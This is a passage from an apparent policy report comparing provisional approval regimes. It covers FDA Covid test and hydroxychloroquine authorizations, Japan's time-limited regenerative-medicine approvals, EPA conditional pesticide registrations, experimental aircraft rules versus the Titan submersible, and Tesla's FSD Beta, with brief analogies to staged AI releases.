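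The FDA had removed 167 antibody tests from its list by November 2020 and 268 by July 2021. It removed tests whose makers had not applied for authorization or had not fixed significant problems in time. By February 2021 it had sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on an import alert, so that officials could stop their tests at the border. Taking a test off the list did not retrieve the kits that laboratories and clinics had already bought, and West and colleagues criticized the FDA for not recalling them. One commercial antibody test stayed on the list for 359 days before the FDA declined to authorize it.

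Monitoring was also weak. The FDA's authorization letters required test makers to report false results. Makers of unauthorized tests had the same duty, but GAO found that the FDA did not clearly tell them so until November 2021. By September 2021 the agency had identified only five reports about unauthorized tests, although it received more than 18,000 about all Covid-19 tests by the end of that year. FDA officials thought few people might be using the unauthorized tests, while GAO suggested that the makers might not have known they had to report. Nobody could settle the question because the FDA did not track how many tests were in use.

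### Hydroxychloroquine: a poor authorization that ended quickly

The FDA authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine and its relative chloroquine for Covid-19 on March 28, 2020, twelve days after announcing the antibody-test policy. Science News' *The FDA has canceled emergency use of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19* reports that the authorization covered hospital patients who could not take part in a clinical trial. President Trump had repeatedly promoted the drugs, and critics accused the FDA of putting politics ahead of science.

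The FDA revoked its emergency use authorization for hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine on June 15, after 79 days. *FDA revokes EUA for hydroxychloroquine, chloroquine* (Mezher, 2020) reports that new information, including clinical trial results, indicated that the drugs might not work. The FDA concluded that it was no longer reasonable to believe they "may be effective", and also cited serious heart problems among their side effects.

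This shows why a formal authorization is useful even when the evidence threshold is low, though it does not show that the FDA was right to authorize the drugs. The FDA had authorized particular drugs for a particular use under stated criteria, so new evidence could show that the drugs no longer met those criteria. It helped that trials were under way, and that the federal agency that had requested the authorization also asked the FDA to end it. A company with a product to defend might have fought the decision, as Makena's manufacturer did for 30 months.

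Revocation also worked for the antibody tests that had authorization. The FDA revoked the authorization of a test made by Chembio in June 2020, after the National Cancer Institute found that it performed poorly. The unreviewed tests had no authorization to revoke, so the FDA had to use warnings, import alerts and its website list.

### Whether the emergency justified the policy

The case for selling before review is that an imperfect diagnostic test can be better than none in an outbreak, because every week without tests lets the virus spread. Groups representing laboratories and manufacturers told GAO that the FDA's flexibility was instrumental in expanding testing early in the pandemic, and two of them thought its earlier insistence on authorization may have held testing back. The FDA had heard from 245 laboratories by May 11 that they would use their own diagnostic tests before review.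 It later found design or validation problems in 82 of 125 applications for such tests, but it worked with the laboratories to fix the problems and refused only several applications.

The argument is much weaker for antibody tests. People with a cough needed to know that week whether they were infectious, and antibody tests could not show this. Researchers needed a few reliable tests for their surveys, and having 164 tests, most of them unreviewed, made it harder to know which to trust. Shah and Shuren maintain that early availability produced important information. That may be true, but a handful of authorized tests could probably have produced most of it.

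Jeffrey Shuren, who headed the FDA's device center, and Timothy Stenzel, who oversaw its work on diagnostic tests, came to a similar view in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2021. Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021) reproduces much of their article. They called the March policy "flawed" and wrote that, in hindsight, they would not have let companies sell antibody tests without review, even with the limits they had imposed. They said other factors may have driven the flood of tests, but accepted that their policy "allowed it to happen".

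They answered the argument from speed by proposing faster review. Before the next outbreak, the government would build the capacity to evaluate tests, so that companies would not each have to find their own patient samples. This would not have helped in March 2020, when the capacity did not exist and reviewers were overloaded. But the FDA could have made antibody tests wait a few weeks while it dealt with diagnostic tests, and the delay would probably have done little harm.

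The FDA also failed to say when sales without review would end. Shuren and Stenzel had planned to revisit the antibody policy once the agency had authorized several tests, but the policy set no date or number. The same problem affected Covid-19 tests more widely. FDA officials told GAO that by the fall of 2020, with nearly 300 tests authorized, the risks of allowing unauthorized ones had begun to outweigh the benefits. At the end of September 2021, the agency had authorized 412 tests and was still allowing another 370 that it had not reviewed. It did not start to phase out unauthorized tests until that November.

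GAO recommended that the FDA decide in advance when it would start and stop allowing unauthorized tests in an emergency. The FDA published guidance on this in September 2025. One factor it will consider is whether the available authorized tests meet the public's needs, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *FDA’s Latest on Emergency Diagnostics and a No-Frills Rescission* (2025).

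## Provisional approvals with and without an end date: Japanese cell therapies and American pesticides

Japan provisionally approves some cell therapies for a fixed term, and the company must apply again before the term runs out. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers some pesticides before it has all the required data, and those registrations continue until someone acts to end them. Japan's deadline forced a decision on a heart treatment that had not been shown to work, but by then the treatment had been approved for almost nine years. The EPA had no such deadline, and for decades it could not reliably say which data companies still owed it.

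### Japan's fixed terms

The Japanese scheme took effect in November 2014 and covers regenerative products, which include gene therapies and treatments made of living cells. According to *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy*, a company must show that its product is safe and can reasonably be expected to work. The health ministry can then approve the product for up to seven years, a limit set by the revised drug law, according to *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval of regenerative medicine*. The company must collect data on treated patients and submit them in a new application for full approval.

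This reverses the burden under American accelerated approval, because the company has to make a case for keeping its product on sale.

The Japanese government had an economic aim as well as a medical one. Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) write in *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* that it created the scheme as part of its growth policy, so that Japan could lead the world in regenerative medicine. Much of the hope rested on induced pluripotent stem cells (iPS cells), adult cells that scientists reprogram so they can grow into almost any tissue. A Japanese researcher had shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in medicine for work on them.

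### HeartSheet: approval after seven patients

Terumo's HeartSheet was a sheet of cells grown from a patient's own muscle, which surgeons placed on the heart. It was for people with severe heart failure whom standard treatments had not helped. Japan approved it in September 2015 for five years, based on a seven-patient study with no control group. The main evidence was the share of blood that the heart's left chamber pumps out with each beat, which stayed the same in five patients and got worse in the other two. The researchers chose this measure only after the study.

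One defense of the decision is that severe heart failure usually gets worse, so a patient who stays the same may have benefited. *Characteristics of Medical Products Comprising Human Cells, Genes, or Tissues* quotes an official at Japan's drug regulator who wrote, as a personal opinion, that HeartSheet had "a certain effect" in patients whom drugs no longer helped. But there was no control group, so nobody could know how seven similar patients would have done without the sheets.

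The safety evidence was also limited. The study reported no serious disturbances of heart rhythm in its seven patients, but even a side effect that affects a third of all patients has about a 6% chance of not appearing in a group that small.

As a condition of approval, Terumo had to provide data on 60 patients treated with HeartSheet and 120 similar patients who had not received it. Halfway through the five years, it had recruited fewer than ten patients, according to *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand*. At that rate, it would have needed at least 15 years to reach 60. In November 2018, the ministry gave Terumo three more years, until September 2023.

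Terumo applied for full approval with data on 49 treated patients and 102 controls. The ministry's expert committee found that Terumo had not shown that treated patients lived longer before dying of heart disease, or that their hearts pumped better. The ministry announced the result on July 19, 2024, and Terumo stopped sales the next day. Even a result in HeartSheet's favor would have been hard to trust, because patients were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and those fit enough for surgery may well have had better prospects to begin with.

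Each HeartSheet treatment cost 14.76 million yen, or about $99,000, so treating 49 patients would have cost more than 720 million yen. National health insurance covered the treatment, and patients paid part of the bill. *Review Mechanisms* objects that patients were in effect subsidizing the company's development costs. In a trial, the company would normally have paid for the treatment.

Hakariya and colleagues think the scheme worked properly at the end, when the ministry judged the data on their merits, but doubt that HeartSheet should have been approved at all. Both points seem right. HeartSheet's withdrawal was much quicker than Makena's in the United States, but it followed a long wait that a stricter first decision would have avoided.

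### Collategene and the other early approvals

Collategene was a gene therapy meant to grow new blood vessels in people with severely blocked leg arteries. Japan approved it in March 2019 on better evidence than HeartSheet had, including a randomized trial in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the drug. Among patients with ulcers, all 11 on Collategene improved, compared with two of the five on placebo. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. The result was weaker for patients with pain. Eight of 16 improved on the drug and two of eight on placebo, so the rates would have been equal if two more placebo patients had improved.

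The post-approval study failed to show that Collategene worked, and the drug left the market in 2024. This suggests that the problems with the Japanese scheme go beyond one badly judged approval. Even a well-designed trial can give misleading results when it has so few patients.

The table, based on data from Hakariya and colleagues, shows the first four products that Japan approved for a limited term. By November 2024, none had full approval.

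| Product and year of approval | Disease | Main evidence at approval | Status in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSheet, 2015 | Severe heart failure | 7 patients, no controls; none improved | Off the market |
| Stemirac, 2018 | Spinal cord injury | 13 patients, no controls; 12 improved | Still provisional |
| Collategene, 2019 | Blocked leg arteries | Randomized trial with 40 patients analyzed, plus 9 in an uncontrolled study | Off the market |
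| Delytact, 2021 | Brain cancer | 13 patients in an interim analysis, no controls; 12 alive after a year | Still provisional |

Some people recover some movement after a spinal injury without a treatment like Stemirac. Stemirac's figures look impressive, but without a control group they can't show how many of the patients would have improved anyway.

### The iPS-cell approvals of 2026

Japan has kept using the scheme. In May 2025 it gave a time-limited approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy that had already missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial. In March 2026 it approved two products made from iPS cells, one for Parkinson's disease and one for heart failure.

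The Parkinson's treatment, Amchepry, is meant to replace the brain cells that make dopamine (Jackon, 2026, *Japan grants conditional, limited approval to a stem cell-based therapy for Parkinson's*). Its maker, Sumitomo Pharma, announced in October that the first patient to receive the approved product had returned to work, according to News On Japan's *First Parkinson's Patient Receives iPS Cell Treatment at Kyoto University Hospital*. One patient's return to work is very little evidence of whether the treatment works.

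The heart treatment is a sheet of heart muscle cells from the same research group as HeartSheet. The group had tested it in eight patients. Japan Today's *1st public insurance-covered iPS heart sheet surgery conducted in Japan* reports that the first operation under public insurance took place in September. The new sheets contain real heart muscle, so HeartSheet's failure does not show that they will fail too. But the evidence may arrive just as slowly. Akhbaar 24 (2026), a Saudi news site, reports a plan to treat 75 patients by 2033, or about 11 a year, compared with about six a year for HeartSheet.

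Officials have tightened the scheme somewhat since it began. In March 2024 the ministry issued its first guidance specifically for these approvals, which includes advice on how companies should plan to evaluate later whether a product works. An advisory subcommittee has also backed earlier applications and rules for withdrawing products that fail their later trials. Hakariya and colleagues want Japan to go further by having confirmatory trials start before approval, as the FDA has been able to require since 2022. HeartSheet's slow recruitment supports their proposal, because a company that had to enroll its first patients before approval would have discovered the difficulty much sooner.

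### Yearly renewal in the European Union

The European Union has a stricter version for medicines. A conditional marketing authorization lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it. The regulator must therefore check on the missing evidence every year, and can respond to a stalled trial long before a seven-year term would expire.

Even with yearly renewal, a drug can stay on the market for years. Translarna, another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received its conditional authorization in 2014. After a required trial failed to confirm the benefit, the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended against renewal in September 2023. The company asked for a re-examination, and the European Commission did not end the authorization until March 2025. A drug generally stays authorized while a renewal decision is pending.

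### Conditional registration of American pesticides

EPA's provisional authorization for pesticides is called conditional registration. Congress created it in 1978, in section 3(c)(7) of the federal pesticide law, to solve a problem of fairness. As EPA's *Conditional Pesticide Registration* explains, the agency had to refuse a new product if it lacked data that current standards required, even when an identical older product was already on sale without those data. The section has three routes:

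- A product that is identical or very similar to a registered one.
- A new use of a registered product.
- A product with a new active ingredient.

The third route carries the most risk, because there is no existing product to compare the pesticide with. EPA must find that the company has not had enough time to produce the missing data, that the pesticide will not cause unreasonable harm in the meantime, and that using it is in the public interest. EPA then gives the company a list of the studies it must still submit, usually due in one to four years.

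The law says that such a registration is for a period long enough to produce the data, but in practice the pesticide stays on sale after that period ends. EPA may cancel the registration if it notices that the company has missed its deadline.

### Two audits and a disputed count

In March 2013 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, published *Superficial Safeguards*, an audit of the system. It found that as many as 65% of more than 16,000 pesticides had first reached the market through conditional registration, which it called a loophole. That August, GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Pesticides* that EPA's database listed 11,205 of 16,156 active registrations, or 69%, as conditional.

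EPA said the number was much too high, for two reasons. Staff could not change a registration from conditional to unconditional in the agency's database, so a product stayed listed as conditional even after the company had supplied everything required. Staff had also used "conditional" for any approval that came with conditions, such as a request to strengthen the warnings on a package. The law does not count these as conditional registrations. Agency officials added that most of the true conditional registrations were for copies of existing products, which in their view met the same safety standard as any other pesticide.

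These are good reasons to distrust the percentages, but they also reflect badly on EPA, whose staff would have had to go through paper files for thousands of products to find the true number. NRDC's *Yes, EPA Pesticide Loophole is a Mess* presents the GAO audit as confirmation of NRDC's own findings. GAO confirmed that EPA's oversight was poor, but it did not endorse the 65% figure. It concluded that nobody knew how many conditional registrations there were. EPA had used the label so loosely that nobody could tell from it which pesticides lacked safety data.

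### The data that EPA could not track

EPA also had no reliable way to tell whether companies had sent the studies they owed, or whether its own staff had read them. Its 20 product managers were each responsible for about 800 registrations. They kept track with spreadsheets, handwritten notes and memory, so EPA could lose track of a missing study when a manager left. GAO had already pointed out the problem in 1986, and EPA had replied that it was developing an automated system.

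EPA sometimes took years to notice that a study was missing or unreviewed. It registered a product containing foramsulfuron, a weedkiller, in November 2002 and asked for two studies of its effects on plants by December 2004. In 2012, during a routine review that it carries out every 15 years, the agency discovered that the studies were missing. It then learned that the company did not intend to do them, and canceled the registration in February 2013. In the case of acetamiprid, an insecticide, the company had submitted a study on honeybees, which EPA received in 2001. About ten years after registering the product, the agency found that it had never reviewed the study.

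EPA officials believed that such cases were rare. They had checked 544 conditional registrations from 2004 to 2010 and reported that companies had completed 96% of the required actions on time. GAO could not verify the figure, partly because EPA could not find some of the supporting documents. The officials could not recall ever canceling a registration because of the later data. This may mean that EPA's first judgments were sound, as EPA's *Updated Conditional Pesticide Registration Web Page Now Available* (2014) argues. But EPA would have had trouble finding its mistakes without knowing which studies had arrived.

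When EPA did act quickly, it was responding to visible damage. In August 2010 it conditionally registered the active ingredient of Imprelis, a DuPont weedkiller, with two studies still owed. The following summer, several states reported that Imprelis seemed to be injuring spruces and pines. DuPont suspended sales on August 4, 2011, and a week later EPA ordered the company to stop selling the product. The system for collecting owed data played no part in alerting EPA to the dying trees.

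### Clothianidin and its bee study

Clothianidin is an insecticide that farmers use to coat seeds. The growing plant takes it up, so small amounts can reach the nectar and pollen that bees eat. EPA conditionally registered it on May 30, 2003, as an alternative to older, more toxic insecticides. EPA scientists were concerned about long-term harm to bees and required the manufacturer, Bayer, to test for it in the field.

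The study was originally due by December 2004. In March 2004, EPA biologist Patrick (2004) noted in *EFED Review of Bayer CropScience's Draft Protocol of a Honeybee Field Study* that the work was behind schedule and that Bayer wanted until May 2005. He did not object, because he preferred a later study to a rushed and deficient one. Bayer had proposed comparing three fields of treated canola with three untreated fields, and he strongly recommended adding a fourth field of each kind. A colleague called six fields the absolute minimum. She also warned that bees can forage up to 10 kilometers from the hive, so they might feed in other fields and make the comparison less clear.

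EPA received the study in August 2006, about ten weeks after the final due date. EPA's *Data Evaluation Record* (2007) concluded that bees feeding on treated canola would take in too little clothianidin to harm them. In 2010 the agency reviewed the study again and found deficiencies. DeCant and Barrett (2010) record in *Revised Assessment for Clothianidin Registration of Prosper T400 Seed Treatment* that EPA had reclassified the study. But EPA decided that clothianidin still met the standard for registration.

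Beekeepers and environmental groups blamed clothianidin for the deaths of bee colonies and petitioned EPA to stop its use. Bayer replied that farmers needed it against resistant pests, and that bee deaths in 2008 had several causes, including incorrect application. The study should have helped settle this dispute, but by 2010 neither side could rely on it much.

Despite these doubts, EPA's *Status of Conditional Registrations under FIFRA sec.3(c)(7)(C) from 2000 through 2022* (2022) still lists the bee study as "Satisfied". The entry is accurate in the narrow sense that Bayer submitted a study and EPA accepted it.

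### What changed after the audits

EPA made the simpler fixes first. By May 2014 it had trained its staff, introduced codes to separate conditional registrations from others, and published a table of the studies that companies owed for new active ingredients. The automated system took much longer. GAO closed its recommendation only after EPA sent further documentation in June 2024, 38 years after the agency first said it was building such a system.

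The larger change is that EPA no longer uses conditional registration for new active ingredients, although it still uses it for new uses and new products. Managers began questioning each proposed conditional registration in late 2010, and officials told GAO that the number fell after that. This suggests that many of the earlier registrations did not need to be conditional.

In December 2011 EPA conditionally registered a nanosilver product, which uses tiny silver particles to kill microbes in textiles. The manufacturer asked EPA to waive many of the required studies, and EPA often refused. In September 2022, almost eleven years after registration, several of the studies were still outstanding, including an algae test due in May 2016.

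### Whether an end date is enough

An end date would have helped with foramsulfuron and nanosilver. If those registrations had expired on the day the studies were due, the companies would have had to produce the data, ask openly for more time, or stop selling. EPA would not have needed a good database to discover that studies were missing. The strongest argument for the Japanese approach is that it still works when the regulator is overstretched or disorganized.

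An expiry date would have made little difference for clothianidin, because Bayer delivered its study only slightly late and EPA accepted it. An expiry date pressures a company to submit something, but the regulator must still be willing to reject a weak study.

HeartSheet also shows that an end date offers limited protection. The law set one from the start, but patients still received an ineffective treatment for years. The ministry had set a low evidence threshold, then extended the term when recruitment failed, and HeartSheet stayed on sale for ten months after the new deadline while officials reviewed the application. Each step was understandable. If the ministry had refused the extension in 2018, it would have given up on getting the evidence after some patients had already had the surgery.

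A deadline several years away is therefore a weak safeguard unless the regulator also enforces earlier targets. The ministry could have required Terumo to enroll, say, 20 patients by the halfway point, and stopped new sales when it had enrolled fewer than ten. Terumo could have continued the study at its own expense, so the ministry could have extended the time for research without extending the time for sales.

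## Experimental aircraft and the Titan submersible

The word "experimental" has a legal meaning for American aircraft but not for American submersibles. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certifies an aircraft as experimental, it limits where the aircraft may fly, who may be on board and whether they may pay. OceanGate itself chose to call its Titan submersible experimental, so the label came with no such limits. The company took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in Titan, which no authority had inspected. Titan imploded in June 2023, killing all five people on board.

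### How an experimental certificate works

An experimental certificate lets people fly an aircraft that has no type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, or that no longer matches its approved design. The aircraft must still be "in a condition for safe operation", according to Lancair Owners' *Blazing a New Trail in a "Special" Place*, an article for owners of kit-built aircraft. The FAA issues the certificate for a stated purpose, such as research, crew training, air racing, exhibition, or flying an aircraft that amateurs built for their own education or recreation. Under *Aircraft having experimental certificates* (2025), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, nobody may fly the aircraft for any other purpose.

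A new experimental aircraft must stay inside an area that the FAA assigns until test flights have shown that the pilot can control it at all its normal speeds and in every planned maneuver, and that it has no hazardous characteristics. For amateur-built aircraft, this stage is called Phase I, and passengers may fly only after it ends, according to Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, an annotated guide to the rules.

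The operator must display the word "experimental" near the entrance and tell each passenger that the aircraft is experimental. A further notice for amateur-built aircraft with more than one seat warns that the aircraft "does not comply with Federal safety regulations for standard aircraft", according to a kit manual hosted by ManualsHive.

Other rules protect people who are not on board. The law firm Shackelford explains that, unless the FAA agrees otherwise, pilots must keep experimental aircraft away from densely populated areas and congested airways, and fly only by day and in good visibility. They must also tell control towers that the aircraft is experimental.

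The FAA can add limits for a particular aircraft. In one set of limits for an exhibition aircraft, it allows passengers on the way to and from an airshow, but not during the display unless they are essential to it.

The rules on carrying people for hire in experimental aircraft have loosened a little. The Code of Federal Regulations used to ban the practice entirely. By May 2025 the ban covered only a list of operations, including any that need an airline or charter certificate, with an exception for some flight training. The FAA amended these rules again in July 2025, as part of a wider revision of regulations for light-sport and other specially certified aircraft.

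American aviation also has a provisional certificate for aircraft that have not finished the normal approval process. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) lets the operator carry only people with "a proper interest" in the flights, or people whom both the manufacturer and the FAA have specifically authorized. This is close to what AI developers call a restricted release, except that the manufacturer doesn't decide alone who may fly.

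### How safe amateur-built aircraft are

These limits do not make experimental aircraft as safe as ordinary ones. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, studied the amateur-built fleet of nearly 33,000 aircraft in *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012). These aircraft made up almost 10% of the general aviation fleet, which is mostly private aircraft, but had about 15% of its accidents in 2011 and 21% of its fatal ones. Each amateur-built aircraft was therefore about 1.6 times as likely as another private aircraft to have an accident that year, and about 2.4 times as likely to have a fatal one. (These figures do not allow for how many hours each aircraft flew.)

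According to AVweb's *NTSB Reports On Homebuilt Study*, the NTSB investigated 222 of the 2011 accidents, in which 67 people died, and drew on a survey of more than 5,000 owners and builders. It also analyzed accident data from 2001 to 2010, and Plane & Pilot's *Amateur-Built Safety* reports that the 2011 results were similar to those from that decade.

*NTSB issues amateur-built aircraft safety recommendations*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, reports that the safety gap was widest on an aircraft's first flight and in a new pilot's early hours with it. The danger of first flights supports the rule against carrying passengers in Phase I. But Phase I doesn't protect someone who buys the aircraft years later. More than half of the 2011 accidents involved used aircraft. This doesn't prove used aircraft are more dangerous, because they may also do more than half of the flying. Still,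 a builder knows how the aircraft was put together and a buyer may not, although both see the same warning notice.

The NTSB made 16 recommendations, 12 of them to the FAA, on certification, flight testing and training. One, which Thomasnet reproduces, is to return an aircraft to Phase I testing when a safety concern makes that necessary. The early restrictions would then apply again.

Based on the NTSB's figures, flying amateur-built aircraft still appears to be a dangerous hobby. The main effect of the rules is to limit that danger to a fairly small number of people, most of whom chose to take the risk and none of whom are paying passengers.

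### How OceanGate used the word

OceanGate built Titan to take five people about 3,800 meters down to the Titanic. Deep-diving submersibles usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, but Titan's was a carbon-fiber cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in June 2026, describes this use of carbon fiber as novel.

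OceanGate's customers paid $250,000 each in 2022 and 2023. The payment made them passengers under American law, which requires the Coast Guard to inspect any submersible that carries even one paying passenger. OceanGate called them "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists", a term from spaceflight, and described the fee as a contribution to training and mission support. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) concludes that the company used the title to conceal that they were passengers. Some helped with small jobs such as cleaning the submersible, but others simply went for the ride.

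OceanGate had registered an earlier submersible for oceanographic research, a status that brings very little oversight. When the Coast Guard's Miami office insisted that only oceanography students could come along, the company went back to the San Francisco area, where it had received approval before. It did not apply for any certificate for Titan. An employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist warned in 2017 that the planned Titanic dives would be illegal. He testified that Stockton Rush, the chief executive, replied that he would operate in international waters and would buy a congressman if the Coast Guard ever confronted him.

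OceanGate disclosed in its waiver that no regulatory body had certified the submersible. The waiver also called the vessel experimental and mentioned death nine times. According to the Coast Guard, American commercial maritime rules do not recognize the term "experimental."

### The hull and the monitoring data

OceanGate relied on monitoring to make up for the testing it had not done. Acoustic sensors monitored the carbon fiber for sounds of damage, and strain gauges measured how the hull deformed under pressure. Rush repeatedly promised that this system would give ample warning of a failure.

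He had little basis for the promise. NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) explains that two scale models imploded or nearly did so at less than 3,000 meters. OceanGate then changed its manufacturing method and built the full-size hull without testing another model. It never tested a hull made by the new method until it failed, so it did not know how many dives the hull would survive or what it would sound like before it broke. The company judged the hull's sounds against those of earlier hulls and models made by a different method.

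On July 15, 2022, people aboard Titan heard a loud bang during its 80th dive, and some of the strain readings jumped. The NTSB thinks layers of the hull separated, which would have made the hull more likely to buckle. Its investigators plotted strain against depth and got a straight line for the dives up to and including dive 80, but on the next three dives the line bent at shallow depths. OceanGate had plotted the same readings against time, which hid the change. The NTSB concluded that the company should have taken Titan out of service immediately.

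The two American investigations differ on how much OceanGate could have known. The NTSB found that OceanGate's flawed analysis left the company unable to see the damage. The U.S. Coast Guard is less forgiving, pointing out that the hull had gone quiet during the 2021 dives and became much noisier in 2022, which anyone could see in the dive log without much engineering knowledge. Rush had told people that noise from a hull that had gone quiet would be a warning of danger, yet he ignored it, so the Coast Guard's harsher view seems right.

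OceanGate then left Titan uncovered in a Newfoundland parking lot for most of the winter and did not reply to a $1,750 quote for a cover. The next summer it towed the submersible about 2,900 miles across open ocean. On June 18, 2023, on Titan's 88th dive, the hull failed at a depth of 3,346 meters. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that the acoustic system had not worked as intended on that dive.

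### Staff who objected

In 2019, an OceanGate expedition to the Titanic did not go ahead because of monitoring data. The company's first director of engineering saw worrying readings from its first hull and refused to approve it for the expedition. Rush fired him. The position was vacant in 2023, so there was no director of engineering who could refuse again.

Other objectors also lost their jobs. In January 2018 the director of marine operations wrote an inspection report that described visible flaws in the first hull, and OceanGate dismissed him within days. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OceanGate sued him, and he dropped the complaint. The U.S. Coast Guard believes a timely investigation could have led OceanGate to comply with the law or abandon its Titanic plans. In 2022 a contractor raised concerns, including about the bang on dive 80. A director told her she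 didn't have "an explorer mindset", and the company sent her home early.

OceanGate employees on the last expedition, however, told the NTSB that safety was a priority, and the operations manager described frequent safety meetings. But the biggest hazard they identified was the small boats that carried people to the submersible. A company can be careful about boats and life jackets and still ignore evidence that its main product is failing.

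### The gap in the rules

The law already required an inspection, but OceanGate did not ask for one and no authority made it. Canada's transport department knew that Titan was operating from St. John's, but not that it was unregistered. The international safety guidelines for passenger submersibles are voluntary.

Rush claimed that outside reviewers held back innovation. He was partly right, because the Coast Guard certifies passenger submersibles only to a depth of 150 feet, about as deep as emergency divers can go. The agency could not have approved any passenger vessel to visit the Titanic, however good the design. Industry leaders told the Coast Guard that this limit may encourage operators to break the rules.

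But OceanGate could have sought review elsewhere. The NTSB reports that the nine other known submersibles able to dive to 4,000 meters were all either covered by a military standard or reviewed by a classification society, an independent body that checks ship designs. None of the nine carried passengers. Novel vessels need a legal way to be tested, such as the FAA's experimental certificate provides for aircraft. Under rules like the FAA's, OceanGate could have tested Titan lawfully but could not have sold seats in it.

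The Coast Guard has since recommended that American submersibles meet recognized standards if they carry anyone other than the owner. All three investigations recommended making the international guidelines mandatory. In April 2026 Canada published a bulletin listing its requirements for passenger submersibles, but the Transportation Safety Board of Canada notes that the bulletin is not enforceable.

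### What the passengers agreed to

OceanGate's warnings were partly accurate, but they left out most of what a customer would have needed to judge the risk.

| What OceanGate told people | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Titan was experimental and uncertified | True |
| It had made "fewer than 90 dives" | 49 were by an earlier hull that OceanGate had scrapped, and 35 by the current one |
| 13 dives had reached the depth of the Titanic | True, but the current hull's test dives had gone no deeper than 170 meters before it took customers to the wreck |
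| The 2019 expedition was canceled because the support ship withdrew | OceanGate had found a large crack in the first hull |
| Monitoring would give ample warning | OceanGate had not shown that it would |

Even Titan's true record of 13 successful dives was little help to customers, because a vessel with a one-in-ten chance of imploding on every dive would still have about a 25% chance of completing 13. The risk was probably also rising, since the Canadian investigators think damage built up with each dive. A customer could not have worked this out without the strain data. Experience was evidently not enough either, since one of the five people who died was an expert on deep-sea exploration.

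OceanGate could not have told customers the chance of an implosion, because it had never done the tests that might have shown it. But it could have told them about the bang, the failed models and the cracked hull, and admitted that it did not know how long the hull would last.

The timing of the waiver made refusal harder. OceanGate emailed a draft to at least some customers in advance, but it explained the terms and collected signatures after they had boarded the support ship. Customers could decline to dive at any time, but OceanGate gave no refund to anyone who canceled within six months of an expedition, so someone who had second thoughts on the ship stood to lose $250,000. OceanGate had usually spent the money already, which gave it a strong reason to keep diving.

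The main argument on the other side is that adults may risk their own lives, and the law mostly lets people climb dangerous mountains and fly aircraft they built themselves. This argument depends on people knowing what they are accepting. Titan's passengers had signed a form that repeatedly mentioned death, and Rush trusted the vessel enough to pilot it himself, but OceanGate kept the most important facts from the passengers. Some people would probably have gone even if Rush had told them everything, and the case for stopping them would then have been much weaker.

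It also covers only the people who sign. After Titan disappeared, 11 ships and four aircraft searched more than 12,000 square nautical miles, and one remotely operated vehicle was lost when its operators sent it far below its rated depth. OceanGate had no rescue vehicle standing by, and the support ship first called the Canadian Coast Guard more than eight hours after losing contact. Nobody could have survived the implosion. But if Titan had instead become trapped on the seabed, as it briefly had on dive 80, the U.S. Coast Guard thinks rescuers would probably not have reached it before the oxygen ran out.

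Rescuers accept some danger in their work, but they had no say in whether OceanGate kept a rescue vehicle nearby. People on the ground have no say in where an experimental aircraft flies, so the FAA sets limits on this instead of leaving the decision to the pilot and passengers. Similarly, companies test self-driving software on public roads among drivers and pedestrians who never agreed to take part.

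## Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta and the permits for testing driverless cars

In October 2020 Tesla began letting some customers use unfinished driving software, called Full Self-Driving Beta (FSD Beta), on public roads. Tesla didn't need a regulator's approval because it classed the software as driver assistance. California required a permit for each stage of testing self-driving cars, and in 2023 it suspended two of Cruise's permits 22 days after a serious crash. FSD Beta is the closest precedent for an AI preview because Tesla updated the software remotely while customers were using it.

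### How Tesla expanded the beta

FSD Beta can steer, brake and accelerate on city streets, but the driver must watch constantly and take over when needed. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, and the driver remains legally responsible for the car. California's permits for testing driverless cars cover only higher levels, so FSD Beta did not need one.

There was no federal evidence threshold either. Car makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, according to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. None of those standards measured how well this kind of software drove.

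Tesla at first chose its own testers. In 2021 it introduced a "safety score" based on hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, collision warnings, and how often its older Autopilot system had shut off because the driver ignored warnings. About 1,000 owners with perfect scores got access that October, and Tesla then gradually lowered the required score. This was a sensible start, but four of the five factors measured how people drove without automation. Supervising software that is usually right is a different skill, and even professionals can fail at it. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its paid safety driver was watching a video.

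Tesla withdrew one version of FSD Beta within about a day in October 2021, after it caused false collision warnings and sudden braking. Elon Musk, the chief executive, said such problems were to be expected in beta software and that internal testing could not cover every combination of hardware and conditions. Tesla largely decided for itself whether to withdraw the version, although it also filed a formal recall for the fault.

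In November 2022 Tesla dropped the score requirement and opened the beta to anyone in North America who had bought the option, which then cost $15,000. By early 2023 about 400,000 customers in the United States and Canada had access, and Tesla still called the software a beta.

### The February 2023 recall

On January 25, 2023, NHTSA told Tesla that it had concerns about FSD Beta in four situations and asked for a recall. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists them:

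- Driving through some intersections on a yellow light that had been showing for a while.
- Stopping too briefly at some stop signs.
- Adjusting speed in some places where the limit changes.
- Going straight on from some turn-only lanes.

Michigan Public (2023) reports that NHTSA concluded from its own tests that the software "led to an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety" because it did not follow traffic laws well enough. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but recalled 362,758 cars, saying it was acting out of caution. It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths.

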